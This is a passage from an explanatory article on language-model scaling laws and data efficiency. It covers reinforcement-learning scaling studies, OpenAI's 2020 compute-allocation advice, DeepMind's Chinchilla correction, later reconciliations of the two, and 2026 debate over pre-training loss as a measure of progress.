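Training from scratch can also outperform fine-tuning when there is enough data and compute, even if pre-training does no damage. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of multilingual models with up to 8 billion parameters, compared training on a single language from scratch with fine-tuning an existing multilingual model. Fine-tuning was more efficient up to a threshold of 144 to 283 billion training tokens, depending on the language. Few specialized datasets are close to that large, so pre-training still saves data for most purposes.

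### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives. Data efficiency here means needing fewer interactions with a game or other environment, or fewer practice problems.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied the effect at OpenAI using several video games and a simple digit-recognition task. Game scores do not improve smoothly, so they rated each model by the least compute that any model in the same family would need to reach its score. This rating, raised to a negative power, followed an equation of the same form as Kaplan and colleagues' L(N,S), with one term for model size and one for the number of interactions with the environment instead of training steps. Larger models needed fewer interactions to reach a given score.

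Larger networks also bring only a limited gain in games. In the shooting game StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues estimated that an infinitely wide network would match their largest model's final score after about half as many interactions. Even that network would need 18 million interactions, about 10,000 times as many as a person, to reach a score that a person reaches after a few rounds. For the strategy game Dota 2, they put the gap at a factor of 100 to 1,000. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people start with years of visual experience and these networks started from nothing. Still, it suggests that size alone would not close the gap.

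In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) compared models at equal compute in the survival game Craftax. A larger model led at one compute budget, fell behind a smaller one at three times that budget, and led again at ten times. They suspect that when the larger model fell behind, the models were swapping one skill for another, which requires little extra capacity. At equal compute, the smaller model trained on more of the game, so the result concerns the best use of compute and does not show that the smaller model needed less data.

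For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They further trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. After training on the same number of problems, larger models got fewer answers wrong on a separate test.

The share of wrong answers fell roughly as a power of the number of training problems, and the exponent was larger for larger models. Doubling the number of problems therefore reduced errors by a greater proportion in a large model than in a small one. Beyond 32 billion parameters, the exponent grew more slowly with model size. Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters followed an equation of the same form.

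Tan and colleagues also tested repeating problems while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Using each problem up to 25 times did not significantly hurt performance, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. The training hardly improved performance on programming or science questions, and larger models became worse at logic puzzles. All the models had been pre-trained, and the larger ones generally started with better scores, so the experiment does not separate the effect of size from the effect of what the models learned in pre-training.

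## What did OpenAI staff conclude, and which conclusions have held?

Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their finding about larger models that developers should put most of a growing compute budget into model size, add data slowly, and stop training well before the loss levels off. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Later work overturned the advice to add data slowly, but still found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

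### How the advice follows from the equations

The team looked for the lowest loss they could reach with a fixed amount of compute. In their equation L(N,S), the first term is the model's final loss and the second is the gap remaining above it. A larger model lowers the first term, but the same compute trains it for fewer steps, which raises the second.

Making the model 1% larger reduces the first term by about 0.077%. The number of steps must then fall by about 1%, which increases the second term by about 0.76%. At the best model size these two changes cancel, so the second term is 0.077/0.76 of the first, or about 10%. A compute-efficient run therefore stops at a loss about 10% above the one the model would eventually reach.

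The same equations show how each quantity must grow as the target loss L falls. Model size grows as L^−13.0, the critical batch size as L^−4.8 and the number of steps as L^−1.3. Compute, C, is proportional to the product of all three, so it grows as L^−19.1. Dividing 13.0 by 19.1 shows that model size grows as C^0.68. Kaplan and colleagues give 0.71 for this calculation. They found 0.73 when they picked the best model for each compute budget directly from their training runs, so data grows as C^0.27.

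With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as many tokens. Most of the extra tokens would go into larger batches, and the number of training steps would rise by only 7%.

At the time, researchers usually trained models until the loss was almost flat. The team compared its compute-efficient method with training a model to within 2% of the loss it would eventually reach. To reach the same loss, the compute-efficient method used a model 2.7 times as large, 7.7 times fewer steps and 65% less compute. The model did not have to be exactly the best size, since one between 0.6 and 2.2 times that size needed at most 20% more compute.

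### The trends could not all continue

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their equations would eventually contradict each other. If data grows with compute C only as C^0.27, the lowest loss obtainable from that data falls as roughly C^−0.03. But they predicted that the loss of compute-efficient models would fall faster, as C^−0.05. At some point the predicted loss would be lower than the data allowed.

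OpenAI staff estimated that the crossing would occur at about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, but warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The simplest interpretation was that the equations would fail at or before that point. They also conjectured, more boldly, that models would by then have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

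The crossing required about 9 × 10^23 operations, which the team described as many orders of magnitude away. But by 2021, the AI company DeepMind had trained a language model, Gopher, with 5.8 × 10^23 operations, almost two-thirds of that amount.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI applied the advice to GPT-3 later in 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues write in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that they relied on the scaling analysis when they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

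Other developers also built larger models without training them on more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists Jurassic with 178 billion parameters, Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion. All three were trained on between 270 and 300 billion tokens.

GPT-3 was less extreme than the 2020 equations recommended. The table compares it with two recommendations for the same compute, about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. The first row is calculated from the 2020 trends, assuming training at the critical batch size, and the last row from Hoffmann and colleagues' results.

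| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' trends | 310 billion | 170 billion | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' trends | 50 billion | 1.1 trillion | 22 |

### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate the best way to divide compute between model size and training data.

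"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models," a 2022 DeepMind paper, estimated in three ways how model size and training data should grow with compute. The researchers first trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute, C. The best model size and the number of tokens both grew as C^0.50. They then fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss. This gave exponents of 0.49 for model size and 0.51 for tokens. Finally, they fitted one equation to all the results and obtained 0.46 and 0.54. By all three methods, a developer who doubles the size of a model should roughly double its training data.

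To test this, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. It also needed less compute to run.

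Hoffmann and colleagues agreed with OpenAI's 2020 advice that a compute-efficient run should stop before the model reaches its lowest possible loss, but they concluded that it should process far more tokens than OpenAI had recommended.

The correction also largely removes the contradiction the OpenAI team found. If data grows as C^0.5, the lowest loss that much data allows falls as C^−0.048, almost the same rate as the predicted C^−0.05.

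### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind blamed the learning rate schedule, which sets the size of the parameter updates over the course of training. A schedule usually ends with very small updates, which lower the loss. The OpenAI team had used the same schedule, lasting about 130 billion tokens, for all its models, so the losses it recorded partway through were higher than the models would have reached in shorter runs planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the best model size grew more slowly at larger scales.

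Two later studies attributed most of the problem to other causes. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the difference to OpenAI leaving the embedding tables out of its parameter counts, combined with its use of small models. The tables make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving them out understates the size of small models the most. This makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study using small models and OpenAI's way of counting parameters, they got exponents close to OpenAI's.

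In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the OpenAI result on two datasets and traced its disagreement with DeepMind's Chinchilla result to three causes. The OpenAI team had not counted the computation in the model's last layer, had used too long a warm-up period for small models, and had not adjusted the optimizer settings to the scale of each run. After these were corrected one by one, the results closely matched Chinchilla's. Careful decay of the learning rate was not essential, contrary to what the DeepMind team had suspected.

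The original experiments warmed up the learning rate over 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens at the standard batch size. A small model with a small compute budget might need little more text than that in total, so it would spend much of its training at learning rates that were too low.

### Larger models still need fewer tokens

These corrections change how much of a budget should go to data. They do not reverse the effect of model size on the data needed for a fixed loss. The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results is

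L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the irreducible loss, D counts tokens that the model uses only once, and A, B, α and β are positive constants. A larger N makes the second term smaller. The third term can then be larger without changing the loss, so the model needs fewer tokens.

The equation also limits how much size can save. Start from a compute-optimal model, meaning one whose size and token count give the lowest loss for its compute. Making it 1% larger means training on 1% fewer tokens, and at the optimum the two effects cancel out. This requires

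α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

so the size term is β/α times the data term. Together they make up the reducible loss, which is (1 + β/α) times the data term.

In an infinitely large model, the size term is zero. The data term can therefore grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returns to its original level. Because the data term is proportional to D^−β, the infinitely large model needs this fraction of the original tokens:

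(1 + β/α)^(−1/β)

The published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give 12%. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants fit the data poorly. They reconstructed the data from a figure and obtained exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which agree better with the DeepMind team's other two methods. Their fit gives 14%.

The table gives the same calculation for finite increases in size. In every row, the loss equals that of the original compute-optimal model.

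| Model size relative to the compute-optimal model | Tokens needed, published fit | Tokens needed, corrected fit | Training compute, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 57% | 57% | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 27% | 29% | 2.9 times |
| 100 times | 17% | 19% | 19 times |
| Infinite | 12% | 14% | Infinite |

Doubling the size of a compute-optimal model saves over 40% of the tokens for about 15% more compute, which is worthwhile for a developer who is short of text. Beyond ten times the compute-optimal size, further increases save few additional tokens and require much more compute. The last two rows also extrapolate a long way, since the largest models used in the fit had 16 billion parameters.

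The limit applies only to single-pass training with the original recipe. It also depends on the starting point, since increasing a model's size helps more when the model is smaller than the compute-optimal size.

### Developers now train smaller models for longer

Many current models are in that position. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more data than Chinchilla's rule suggests. Smaller models are cheaper to run, whether for users or during reinforcement learning, which requires generating large amounts of text. The 2020 paper had already mentioned this reason for choosing a smaller model.

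If "100 times" refers to tokens per parameter, either version of the DeepMind equation predicts that a compute-optimal model four to five times as large would reach the same loss with about 4% of the tokens and a fifth of the training compute. This is a large extrapolation, but it shows how much sample efficiency developers may be giving up to make models cheaper to use.

Data quality also matters, but the OpenAI experiments could not show this because all the models trained on the same collection of text. Patel and Han combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained small models on each combination, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better datasets reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

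This result weakens any reading of the 2020 slogan that treats data as a secondary concern. It doesn't directly test big models against big data, because the recipes differed in architecture and optimizer, and the newer datasets were better filtered as well as larger. Patel and Han also think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from a wider mix of text.

### What the loss has come to mean

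The 2020 paper did not settle whether lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. Two people closely tied to this research returned to the question in late 2026.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pre-training losses since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that modern AI methods mostly use the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset. He proposed that companies use the loss as a shared measure of progress when setting safety limits.

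Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who all co-wrote the 2020 paper, had left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, as Contrary Research recounts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. However, loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterward.

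OpenAI's own models show how large that gain can be. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reproduces the figures from Kaplan's article. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
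| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below o1 and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes GPT-4.5's lower loss to its larger size. That fits the 2020 finding that larger models reach lower losses, but GPT-4.5 may also have trained on more text, so its lower loss does not establish that it was more sample-efficient.

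The link between compute and loss has also changed. The 2020 equations describe how loss falls with additional compute when the training recipe stays the same. Kaplan now writes that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from better algorithms. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.
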